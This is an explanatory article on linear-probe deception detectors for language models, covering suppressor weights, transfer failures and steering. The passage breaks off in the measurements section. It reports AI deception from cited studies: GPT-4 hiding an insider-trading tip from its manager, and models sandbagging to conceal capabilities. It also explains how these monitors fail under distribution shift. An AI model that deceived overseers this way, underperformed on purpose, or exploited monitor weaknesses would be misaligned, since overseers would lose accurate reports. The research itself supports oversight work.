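# Noise-cancelling weights in linear probes and what they mean for lie detectors

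## How a linear probe becomes a lie detector

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal activity as input. It multiplies each number in that activity by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Since the early 2020s, researchers have fitted linear probes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to try to detect false statements, lies and deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual argument that a model might write harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is harmful, and that a monitor that reads only the text could miss this.

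Probes take little compute, and they are often nearly perfect on data that resemble their training data. On other data they often do much worse. One of several possible causes is easy to overlook because it comes from the same fitting that makes the probe accurate. Some of the weights only cancel unrelated variation in the activations, which makes the signal easier to detect.

### From text to a vector

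A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in several probe studies, has 32 layers and holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from the lists of that token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's list. This running total is called the residual stream. Researchers usually fit probes to its values at a given token and layer, which are called activations.

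One such list is a vector x, a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A single dimension rarely means much on its own, but a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many dimensions, may mean more. For example, true statements might on average lie further along some direction than false ones.

A statement has many tokens, but a detector has to give one verdict. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the vector over the punctuation mark at the end of the statement, and they justified the choice with an experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that included the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and then asked for a verdict of true or false. They reran the prompt many times, each time replacing the activations at one token and one layer with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations at the city's name pushed the verdict towards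 "true". So did replacing those at the end of the statement and its full stop, although the text there is identical in both prompts. Information about the whole statement had apparently collected at that point.

For longer responses, averaging over tokens is more common. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) average the activations over all tokens of the assistant's reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fit their probe to individual tokens and average the scores afterwards, which for a linear probe gives the same number as scoring the averaged vector. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead ask the model whether it lied in its last message and take the activations at its "yes" or "no". Researchers usually choose the layer by trying them all and keeping the best, which for most probes is somewhere in the middle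 of the model.

### Three ways to choose the weights

The probe's score is

s(x) = w · x + b

where the weight vector w holds one weight for each activation dimension, and b is a constant that shifts every score by the same amount. Fitting a probe means choosing w and b from labelled examples. Three rules cover most of the literature.

The simplest weight vector is the difference of means, δ, which is the mean activation of the deceptive examples minus that of the honest ones. Marks and Tegmark call a probe with these weights a mass-mean probe. It ignores how widely the examples scatter around their means.

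Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936, takes the scatter into account. It uses the within-class covariance Σ, a table that records how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together among examples with the same label. The rule is

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ lowers the weight on directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. It also puts weight on a direction that carries no information about the label if that direction shares some of its scatter with an informative one. This weight, called a cancelling weight, subtracts the shared scatter.

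Logistic regression never computes Σ, but it tends to find much the same direction. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ. In their own work, they apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only when the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples.

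Real training sets are limited. The roleplaying set on which Yoo and Skapars train has 231 usable responses, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. With so many more dimensions than examples, countless weight vectors separate the two classes perfectly, so training accuracy can't be used to choose between them. Researchers therefore add a regularization penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The usual penalty, called ridge or L2, is λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength. A weight then stays large only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Yoo and Skapars use λ = 10. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried several values in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and chose 1.

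Both teams first rescale every dimension to the same variance. Otherwise the penalty would fall more heavily on dimensions with a narrow range, which need large weights to have any influence. The shortage of data also affects linear discriminant analysis. A 4,096-dimensional Σ estimated from 231 examples can't be inverted without some fix, such as adding a constant to its diagonal, which works much like a ridge penalty.

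### How to grade a detector

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing. Values below 0.5 also occur, when the probe tends to score honest responses above deceptive ones.

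AUROC involves no threshold, but a working monitor needs one. A common approach is to set it so that 1% of ordinary, harmless chat responses trigger an alarm, then report recall, the share of deceptive responses that the probe catches. At that rate, a million harmless responses would produce 10,000 false alarms. The threshold is also easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, they found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the chat responses, while the probe scored each response by its average. Setting the threshold from averages too lowered recall on roleplayed lies from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC cannot have changed, because the ranking of the responses stayed the same.

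### Truthfulness and deception

Truthfulness is a property of a statement, whereas deception is something one party does to another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, explicitly excluding mistakes and hallucinations. A model that gets a date wrong has written something false without trying to mislead anyone. A trading agent that lists three valid reasons for a trade but omits its actual one may mislead its manager without saying anything false.

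Marks and Tegmark study only the truthfulness of plain factual statements. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, they count this as compliance and exclude it from their data.

Many detectors target lying, which falls between the two. Cooney and colleagues adopt a definition on which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. Whether a false statement is a lie therefore depends on what the model believes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks often fail to separate a model's ignorance from active deception. Roleplay makes lies even harder to identify. Suppose a model instructed to play a conspiracy theorist writes that the Moon landing was staged. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie because it measures belief by what the model consistently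 says as its default assistant self with no incentive to lie. Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is deceiving anyone.

These distinctions matter because a probe fitted for one target may respond to a related one. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a short summary of the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Apollo Research reports that its probe gave far fewer alarms on chat unrelated to deception, but concedes that the probe may partly detect text about deception.

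### What researchers train on

The oldest kind of training data is a list of true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell compiled one covering six topics for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying* (2023), and later teams have reused it many times. Marks and Tegmark built stricter sets from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and added negated versions of the same sentences.

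The other standard method keeps the statement fixed and varies the instruction. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then insert a fact such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as the model's own reply. They also insert the same reply after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe has to identify which instruction preceded the reply. The researchers discard the last five tokens of the reply so that the activations come from before the point where the sentence becomes true or false.

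This removes differences in the text of the reply, but it makes the label perfectly correlated with the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that a probe can then succeed by detecting the instruction. The instruction would be a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. A cancelling weight is a different problem because it sits on a direction that does not correlate with the label even in training.

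Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes under different set-ups and found that the wording of the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on validation data from other deception datasets. The choice of facts accounted for 2.5%, and the layer for 2.7%. They conclude that these probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of the statement. The figures are consistent with that, but a probe that had learned to detect the phrasing of the instructions would produce much the same pattern.

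Training sets also differ in size. Of the eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues re-created, one is trained on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "yes" and "no", and another is trained on 129,776 responses.

### What researchers test on

The tests are meant to be more realistic. In roleplaying tests, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. The insider-trading tests are based on Apollo Research's *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). In that study, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader in a simulated company, received an illicit tip, traded on it, and consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager, although nobody had told it to deceive.

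Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* treats it as a safety problem because a model could pass a test by hiding a dangerous capability. Experimenters usually induce sandbagging by instructing the model to do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one study in which researchers used the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information.

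Yoo and Skapars use four such datasets, all from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with the following numbers of responses:

| Dataset | What the model does | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | Answers in a simple scenario that offers a chance to lie | 59 | 172 |
| Insider trading, report | Explains its trade to its manager | 194 | 61 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | Having hidden the tip, answers a direct question about it | 38 | 84 |
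| Sandbagging | Underperforms on some tasks, on instruction | 375 | 246 |

Another model, GPT-4o, assigned the labels. It marked a further 766 of the 1,995 responses as ambiguous, and Yoo and Skapars left those out. More than a third of the responses were therefore hard to classify, even though researchers had designed the scenarios to produce clear cases.

### Why transfer matters

Ideally a detector would train on the kind of deception it is supposed to catch, but hardly any labelled examples exist. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an AI system socially engineered real people, but there are too few such incidents to make a training set. They are also hard to label. According to Smith and colleagues, calling a response strategically deceptive requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which its behaviour alone may not settle. They give the example of a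 model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may not be trying to mislead Alice at all, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to behave deceptively, and for most found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

A lie detector therefore nearly always depends on transfer, meaning that its developers fit it to one distribution of data and apply it to another without refitting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much performance can drop as a result. Its five probes had AUROCs from 0.948 to 1.000 on new examples of the kind they were fitted to, but the best probe reached only 0.722 on two other deception datasets pooled together. Much of the drop came from the dataset of roleplayed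 lies, where the answers themselves differ and no probe scored above 0.706. In the other dataset, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95.

The fitting rule also mattered, but neither rule was consistently better. With last-token activations, logistic regression fell from 0.996 to 0.571 on the pooled data, while the mass-mean probe fell from 0.948 to 0.696. With averaged activations, logistic regression did better.

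Most explanations of why a probe fails on new data start with a possible change in δ, the difference between honest and deceptive activations. But the weights Σ⁻¹δ also depend on Σ, as do logistic regression weights, though less obviously. Σ describes how everything else in the training data varies together, including topic, length, tone and prompt format. It will be very different for a set of one-line facts about whales and cities than for a stock trader's reports to a manager. If part of the weight vector is there to subtract noise, that part may stop working when the noise changes.

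## Theory: why the best probe weights directions that say nothing about lying

The rule w = Σ⁻¹δ can put a large weight on a direction along which honest and deceptive examples have the same mean. Removing that weight makes the probe worse on data like its training data. Psychologists found the same effect in ordinary regression more than eighty years ago, and brain researchers later worked out how to interpret such weights.

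### Suppressor variables

In 1941 the psychologist Paul Horst noticed that a variable can improve the prediction of an outcome it is uncorrelated with, because it is correlated with the other predictors. He named such variables suppressors because they suppress variation in the other predictors that is unrelated to the outcome, as Tzelgov and Henik (1991) recount in *Suppression situations in psychological research*.

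Kim (2019), an article on the causal structure behind suppression, retells Horst's best-known example, a 1966 account of predicting pilots' navigational skill. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with that skill, but when Horst added it to a regression that already used technical ability, it received a negative weight and the prediction improved substantially. Some pilots may have scored well on the technical test partly because they were good with words, which didn't help them navigate. Subtracting some of the verbal score would have corrected for this. Kim also found the idea in a 1939 paper by Mendershausen, which described a "clearing variate" that has no causal connection with the outcome and only clears another variable of a disturbance.

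The relative gain from adding a suppressor depends only on r, its correlation with the predictor. If the predictor alone explains a share R² of the outcome's variance, the two together explain R²/(1 − r²). That is about 1.33 times R² when r = 0.5 and about 3.6 times R² when r = 0.85.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model had only two activation dimensions, and that half of the examples were deceptive (y = +1) and half honest (y = −1). Let the activations be

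x₁ = y + c + e₁

x₂ = c + e₂

Here c is something unrelated to lying, such as how formal the text is. It has variance 4. The terms e₁ and e₂ are small disturbances, each with variance 0.25. All three are normally distributed and independent of each other and of y.

The class-mean difference is δ = (2, 0), so x₂ alone can't tell the classes apart. Its AUROC is 0.5. But x₂ is a fairly good measurement of c, and c is what makes x₁ hard to read. Within each class, both dimensions have variance 4.25, and their covariance is 4. Applying the rule gives

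w = Σ⁻¹δ ∝ (4.25, −4) ∝ (1, −0.94)

The probe therefore scores an example as x₁ − 0.94x₂. Subtracting all of x₂ would remove c completely, but it would also bring in all of e₂. The best compromise is to subtract 4/4.25 of x₂, which is the fraction of x₂'s variance that comes from c.

How much does this help? When scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, only one quantity matters for AUROC. It is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, which is the gap between the class means of the score divided by the score's standard deviation within a class. Take one deceptive and one honest example at random. The difference between their scores has a mean equal to the gap and a variance twice that of a single score. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore

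AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The class-mean difference, used as a probe, reads only x₁. Its gap is 2 and its standard deviation is √4.25, or 2.06, so its SNR is 0.97 and its AUROC is 0.75. The best probe also has a gap of 2, because x₂ adds nothing to the gap, but its variance is only 0.49. The term c contributes 0.01 of that variance and the two disturbances contribute the rest. The best probe's SNR is 2.87 and its AUROC is 0.98. The difference is larger for a monitor whose threshold lets 1% of honest examples trigger an alarm. At that threshold, the best probe catches 71% of deceptive examples and the class-mean difference catches 9%.

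x₂ is a suppressor in Horst's terms. Its correlation with x₁ is 0.85, and adding it to a linear regression on x₁ raises the explained share of the label's variance from 0.19 to 0.67.

### Filters and patterns

The same arithmetic applies to decoding brain recordings, where researchers commonly mistook a large weight for evidence that a brain area takes part in the process under study. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why this is wrong and warns about a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut. In one of its examples, the first of two recording channels carries the signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second carries only the distractor. The best weights are 1 and −1, so judging by weight size, the second channel looks as important as the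 first. In another example, the channel without the signal gets a positive weight twice as large as the other channel's, because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models from backward models. A forward model describes how the data arise from the signal. The simplest is x = as + ε, where x is the data, s is the signal, ε is everything else, and a, which they call the activation pattern, lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A backward model estimates the signal from the data as w · x, and they call its weights, w, a filter. A probe is a filter. A good filter has to pick up the signal and reject everything else. A single weight can do both at once, so the weights alone don't show which purpose each one serves.

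It is possible to convert a filter into a pattern. For a single score the formula is

a = Cov(x) w / Var(w · x)

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes together. The result gives the covariance of each dimension with the score, divided by the score's variance. In the worked example, Cov(x) has 5.25 and 4.25 on its diagonal and 4 off it. Multiplying it by (1, −0.94) gives (1.49, 0), and the variance of the score is also 1.49. The pattern is therefore (1, 0). The weight on x₂ has disappeared, because the subtraction is tuned so that the final score no longer varies with x₂ at all.

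In linear discriminant analysis, the filter is Σ⁻¹δ and the pattern is always proportional to δ, the difference between the class means. Converting the filter to a pattern therefore adds nothing to a direct comparison of those means. For logistic regression and regularized probes, the pattern is only approximately proportional to δ.

To test this effect in more dimensions, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. A weak signal appeared in the two left corners, and a distractor six times as strong appeared in the two upper corners, so they overlapped at the upper left. They fitted logistic regression to 100 such datasets. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.76 with a ridge penalty and 0.65 with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. After they converted the weights to patterns, the correlations were between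 0.96 and 0.99. Across datasets, all the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained the distractor but no signal.

They also report that, in practice, filters fitted to recordings of the same person doing the same task in the same session often differ considerably, while the patterns stay relatively stable. The theory predicts this if the signal stays the same while the background noise changes. The observation is relevant to transfer, but it concerns only brain recordings, and they give no figures for it.

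### The cancelling component

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and few of them will be as clean as x₂. A definition for the general case splits the weight vector into a part that points along δ and a part at right angles to it:

w = kδ + w⊥, with w⊥ · δ = 0

The second part, w⊥, is the cancelling component. It can't widen the gap between the classes' scores, which is w · δ, because w⊥ · δ is zero. It can improve the probe only by reducing the score's variance. In the worked example, w⊥ is (0, −0.94). It accounts for 47% of the squared length of w, and the angle between w and δ is 43 degrees.

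When does a probe need such a component? Suppose that activations vary equally in every direction, with variance σ², except for one direction u of unit length that has an extra variance τ². The best weights are then

w ∝ δ − [τ²/(σ² + τ²)] (u · δ) u

This is δ with most of its overlap with u removed. If u is at right angles to δ, nothing needs cancelling, however large the variance along u. Otherwise, the correction grows with both the overlap and the variance. In the example, c raises both dimensions equally, so u is the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, and the formula gives the same weights as before. A language model represents many properties of a text in a limited number of dimensions, so we should expect some overlap between the direction of lying and other directions.

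A probe can have a cancelling component even when every dimension is informative. Suppose the class means differ equally in two uncorrelated dimensions, δ = (1, 1), and the second has four times the variance of the first. The best weights are (1, 0.25), which split into 0.625 × (1, 1) plus a cancelling component of (0.375, −0.375). The classes don't differ along the cancelling direction, but it is correlated with the sum of the two dimensions. Down-weighting the noisier dimension is therefore the same operation as subtracting noise, written in different coordinates.

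Rescaling a dimension also changes the split. If the values of x₂ were doubled, its weight would halve to −0.47 and the cancelling component would fall from 47% of the squared length to 18%, but every example would still get the same score. A statement like "half of this probe's weight is cancelling" is therefore meaningful only for a particular choice of scale. Many researchers standardize activations before fitting, and a percentage computed then can't be compared with one computed on raw activations.

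### Three reasons for a weight that does not transfer

Cancelling weights are easy to confuse with spurious cues and noise-fitted weights because all three can make a probe perform better on training data than on new data.

With a spurious cue, such as the wording of the instruction, the class means really do differ in the training data. More data of the same kind would not remove the cue, and the class-mean difference picks it up just as the best probe does.

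If we add a third dimension to the example that is unrelated to lying and to the other two dimensions, its class means will still differ a little by chance in a small sample. The roleplaying set has 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses. Even if none of the 4,096 dimensions carried any signal, about 200 of them would show a gap of more than 0.3 standard deviations between the classes. Weights based on such gaps are noise-fitted. Small samples also contain accidental correlations between dimensions, which lead a probe to subtract one dimension from another for no good reason. These weights look like cancelling weights, but they disappear with more data.

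| | Cancelling weight | Spurious cue | Noise-fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do class means differ along the direction in training? | No | Yes | Only by accident |
| Effect of more data of the same kind | Estimate becomes more exact | Estimate becomes more exact | Weight shrinks towards zero |
| Does the class-mean difference share the problem? | No | Yes | Yes, where the means differ by accident |
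| What makes it fail | Noise covaries differently | Cue no longer goes with the label | Any fresh data, even of the same kind |

A probe that does badly on held-out examples from its own dataset has weights fitted to noise. If it does well there but badly on other datasets, the cause may be a spurious cue or a failed cancellation. Comparing the fitted probe with one that uses the class-mean difference helps to separate these two causes, because a spurious cue will usually hurt both probes, while a failed cancellation hurts only the fitted one. The comparison is less conclusive when several problems occur together, as they probably do in most deception datasets.

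They can also interact, because cancellation makes the probe better at detecting whatever δ contains. If the gap in x₁ came from the phrasing of the instruction and had nothing to do with lying, subtracting c would turn a poor detector of the phrasing into an excellent one, and the training AUROC would still rise from 0.75 to 0.98.

One can test how much a fitted probe depends on correlations between dimensions by shuffling each dimension's values separately across the examples in each class, then refitting the probe. Shuffling keeps the class means but removes the correlations within each class, so the refitted probe can't use one dimension to cancel noise in another. In the worked example, its weights are (1, 0). In general, it still divides each entry of the class-mean difference δ by that dimension's variance, so its weights match δ only after the dimensions have been scaled to the same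 variance.

### Can a change of coordinates remove the problem?

Since suppression depends on correlations, one might try removing them first. Whitening does this with a linear transformation that makes all dimensions uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Explanation methods give each input feature of a model an importance score, and earlier work had found that many popular ones give suppressors high scores even when the model is linear. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether whitening prevents this.

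For a two-dimensional problem of the same form as the worked example, they derived the best weights after each of five transformations. Four of them left a non-zero weight on the second dimension. The worked example shows why. After sphering, the most common kind of whitening, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.59). Sphering mixes some of x₁ into the second dimension, so that dimension no longer measures only c, and its class means now differ. In whitened coordinates w and δ point the same way, so there is no cancelling component, but the probe gives every example the same score as before because the subtraction now happens inside the transformation.

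The fifth transformation, partial regression, did bring the weight to zero. It replaces each dimension with what remains after predicting it from the others. But in the worked example, x₁ becomes x₁ − 0.94x₂, which is the original probe. The new second dimension gets no weight because the new first dimension already includes the cancelling. Clark and colleagues add that the result doesn't extend to higher dimensions.

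In experiments by Clark and colleagues, a model had to recognize which of two block shapes appeared in small synthetic images with noisy backgrounds. Smoothing the background correlated neighbouring pixels, which turned some background pixels into suppressors. Averaged across 16 explanation methods and three types of classifier, sphering and two close relatives made explanations nearly as good as they were with uncorrelated noise. Partial regression was one of the two least effective transformations, although it was the only one that succeeded in the two-dimensional analysis. The gains also varied considerably between explanation methods. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection, because it has to mix informative and uninformative components whenever there are more underlying sources than features. This is widely thought to be true of language models,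 which have far more properties to represent than dimensions.

Another approach converts the explanation instead of changing the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the filter-to-pattern conversion to non-linear classifiers. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation to the classifier around one input, then measures how each feature covaries with the approximation's output across real examples near that input. In a test problem with three features, the label depended on the product of two hidden signals, and the third feature contained only the noise that contaminated the other two. Three standard methods gave this third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

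On the larger image benchmarks, PatternLocal usually did better than the other explanation methods. The exception was the task with moving shapes on a correlated background, where simple edge detectors that ignore the classifier matched or beat it. Gjølbye and colleagues say PatternLocal's main limitation is that it needs representative data near each input. The linear conversion has a milder form of this limitation, because a pattern depends on both the weights and a dataset. A pattern computed on training data therefore describes the probe's behaviour only on training data.

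### What happens when the data change

A cancelling weight relies on x₂ moving together with the noise in x₁, as it does in the training data. The next table keeps the fitted weights fixed and changes the data. Lying still moves x₁ by the same amount in every row. The last column shows what a probe refitted to the new data could achieve.

| New data | Fitted probe (1, −0.94) | Class-mean difference (1, 0) | Refitted probe |
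|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Variance of c rises from 4 to 16 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Mean of c rises by 5 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| c disappears | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| x₁ and x₂ keep their variances but become uncorrelated | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ reverses | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

In the first four rows, c still enters both dimensions equally or is absent. The variance of c has little effect on the fitted probe. If the new texts vary far more in formality, the probe's AUROC drops by less than 0.01, while that of the class-mean difference falls from 0.75 to 0.64. If c vanishes, the subtraction serves no purpose and adds a little of e₂ to the score, which lowers the probe's AUROC by about 0.02 compared with using x₁ alone. The class-mean difference becomes the better probe only if the variance of c falls from 4 to below 0.22.

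In the last two rows, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ disappears or reverses. If x₂ in the new data responds to some other property, such as text length, instead of formality, subtracting 0.94 times x₂ removes none of the noise in x₁ and adds a large unrelated disturbance. The variance of the score rises from 0.49 to 8.0. If the correlation reverses, the variance rises to 15.5, because the subtraction adds to the noise it used to remove. In both cases the probe performs worse than the class-mean difference, although nothing about lying has changed.

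A partial change may do less damage. If the two dimensions keep their variances, the fitted probe stays ahead as long as their covariance remains above 2, half its training value. The same halfway point applies to any pair of dimensions like these, provided the suppressor's variance doesn't change. So a cancelling weight can still help after the link between the two dimensions weakens substantially. With thousands of dimensions, however, a probe may depend on many such links, and the two-dimensional calculation doesn't show how many of them the probe can lose at once.

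The cancelling weight can also limit false alarms when the mean of c shifts, which AUROC doesn't measure because it ignores the threshold. Suppose developers set each probe's threshold on training data so that 1% of honest examples trigger an alarm. If the mean of c then rises by 5, perhaps because the monitored texts are all more formal, the mean of x₁ also rises by 5, and the class-mean-difference probe gives false alarms on 54% of honest examples. The fitted probe's mean score rises by only 0.3, and its false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 2.8%.

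The fitted probe is also protected when c disappears, and still catches 71% of deceptive examples at its old threshold. Although the class-mean difference now has an AUROC of 0.998, it catches almost none of them at its old threshold, which had to be very high to allow for the variation in c. But when the two dimensions become uncorrelated, the fitted probe's false-alarm rate jumps from 1% to 28%, while that of the class-mean difference stays at 1%.

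Cancelling weights can therefore help or hurt transfer, depending on whether the noise and the signal dimension stay coupled in the same way on new data. The amount of noise can change greatly without much harm. A difference in topic might change the amount of noise or the coupling. If a property such as formality affects the activations in the same way everywhere, because the same model computes it, the cancellation should carry over. But there is no reason to expect the correlation elsewhere if it came from the make-up of the training set, for example because all the long texts in it happened to be formal.

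### Repairing the weights without new labels

When only the noise has changed, new labels aren't necessary. The rule w = Σ⁻¹δ has two ingredients, and a developer can take δ from the old labelled data and Σ from the new data. The apparent obstacle is that Σ is the covariance within each class, which seems to require knowing the classes. But the covariance of the unlabelled data as a whole, T, differs from Σ only by a term along δ:

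T = Σ + p(1 − p) δδᵀ

where p is the share of deceptive examples and δδᵀ is the matrix of all products of the entries of δ. A standard identity for inverting such a sum gives

T⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹δ / [1 + p(1 − p) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The denominator is a single positive number, so T⁻¹δ and Σ⁻¹δ point in the same direction. The share of deceptive examples affects only the length of the weight vector, and the length doesn't affect the ranking. In the worked example with the reversed correlation, this procedure changes the weight on x₂ from −0.94 to +0.94 and raises the AUROC from 0.64 back to 0.98 without using any labels.

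Haufe and colleagues describe the same use of their formula. They write that if a new dataset has the same signal sources as an old one but different noise, a filter built from the old pattern and the new covariance can be better than the original filter.

The repair depends on δ having the same direction in both datasets. If it doesn't, T contains the new class difference, and the calculation treats part of the real signal as noise. Suppose that lying also moves x₂ in the new data, half as much as it moves x₁, and that the noise is unchanged. The old weights then reach 0.86, but weights repaired with the old δ and the new T reach only 0.84, because the repair subtracts more of x₂ even though x₂ is now informative. The loss is small in this case, but it shows that the repair can make the results worse. The threshold also has to be reset using examples known to be honest, which are much easier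 to collect than examples of deception.

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so estimating it well takes many thousands of examples or some form of regularization. These examples don't need labels, which makes them fairly easy to collect.

A developer can also use unlabelled data to spot a problem before collecting any labels. Converting the old weights into a pattern with the new covariance shows which directions the score follows on the new data. In training, the pattern was (1, 0), in line with δ. Without the correlation, it becomes proportional to (1, −0.76), so the score now depends heavily on x₂.

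### Detecting is not steering

As well as reading activations, researchers change them through steering, which means adding a vector during the model's computation to make the model more honest or more deceptive. In the worked example, it would be a mistake to use a good probe's weights as that vector.

The activations were built by adding y along (1, 0) and c along (1, 1). Adding a multiple of (1, 0), the class-mean difference, therefore makes an example more deceptive and changes nothing else. Adding the probe's weights (1, −0.94) instead raises y by 1.94 and lowers c by 0.94, so the text would become more deceptive but also less formal. The cancelling weight helps a detector because it makes the score insensitive to c, but it harms steering because adding it changes c. When Marks and Tegmark introduced the mass-mean probe, they pointed out that the direction that best separates true from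 false statements need not be the one along which truth varies.

In an online discussion titled *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering*, one participant argued instead that a probe should use the direction that represents a feature, while steering should use a vector at right angles to all the other features, so as not to disturb them. The participant later conceded that the best probe is also at right angles to the other features, and that the argument might therefore fail. Which vector is right for steering depends on how the rest of the model uses the activations. If later layers measure each feature by projecting onto its direction, only a vector at right angles to the other features leaves them undisturbed. If later layers first untangle the overlapping directions, as a well-fitted probe does, adding the feature's own direction changes only that feature. We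 can't tell from the mathematics which holds for a given model. Another participant linked the question to what Wattenberg and Viégas called the predict/control discrepancy in 2024.

Statisticians have had a similar argument about suppressors. Kim shows that the classical suppressor has the same causal structure as an instrumental variable, which is related to a presumed cause and is related to the outcome only through that cause. Handbooks of psychological measurement recommend including suppressors in a regression, but researchers in causal inference warn against simply including instrumental variables, because doing so amplifies any bias from unmeasured common causes. Kim attributes the conflicting advice to different goals, since psychological measurement researchers want to predict the outcome and causal inference researchers want to explain what causes it.

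*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting instructions, places the difference of means, the covariance-corrected direction and the logistic regression direction at different points of a "probe-versus-steer geometry". In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues penalize models during training for relying on an unwanted concept or expressing it. They can read the concept from the activations with a linear probe or with the projection onto a difference of means. When they trained a language model to be less harmful, a difference-of-means direction applied to a frozen copy of the original model led to less harmful output, at equal usefulness, than probes they kept updating. That comparison doesn't isolate the choice of direction, because freezing the copy may also have helped.

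The difference of means is also an imperfect steering vector, because it contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the deceptive texts in the training data are also longer, adding δ will push the model towards longer text as well as deceit.

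## Measurements: how probe weights compare with the difference between class means

The theory predicts that a probe's weights can point far from the class-mean difference δ even though its activation pattern stays close to δ. Data from several 2026 studies can be used to check this in language models. Most of the data concern properties other than lying, so they are better evidence about how linear probes behave than about lie detectors specifically.

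### Weights and patterns in 150 probes

The most direct comparison comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering; they did not study lying. They copied the activations from the reasoning, one token at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether that run now gave the correct answer. They then fitted 150 logistic regression probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, to predict this outcome from the copied activations. At the middle of the three layers, the mean AUROC on held-out questions was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B.

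For each probe they computed the weight vector, the activation pattern and the class-mean difference. The pattern and the class-mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The weight vector was far from both, and its median cosine with the pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen (angles of 73 and 77 degrees). So in a typical probe, more than 90% of the squared length of the weight vector is at right angles to δ, compared with 47% in the worked example.

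The 0.99 is mainly evidence that Mehrafarin and Konstas's logistic regression probes behave much like linear discriminant analysis. They computed all three vectors on the probe's own training data, where the conversion turns the weights of linear discriminant analysis into δ exactly, even if those weights fit only chance patterns in that data.

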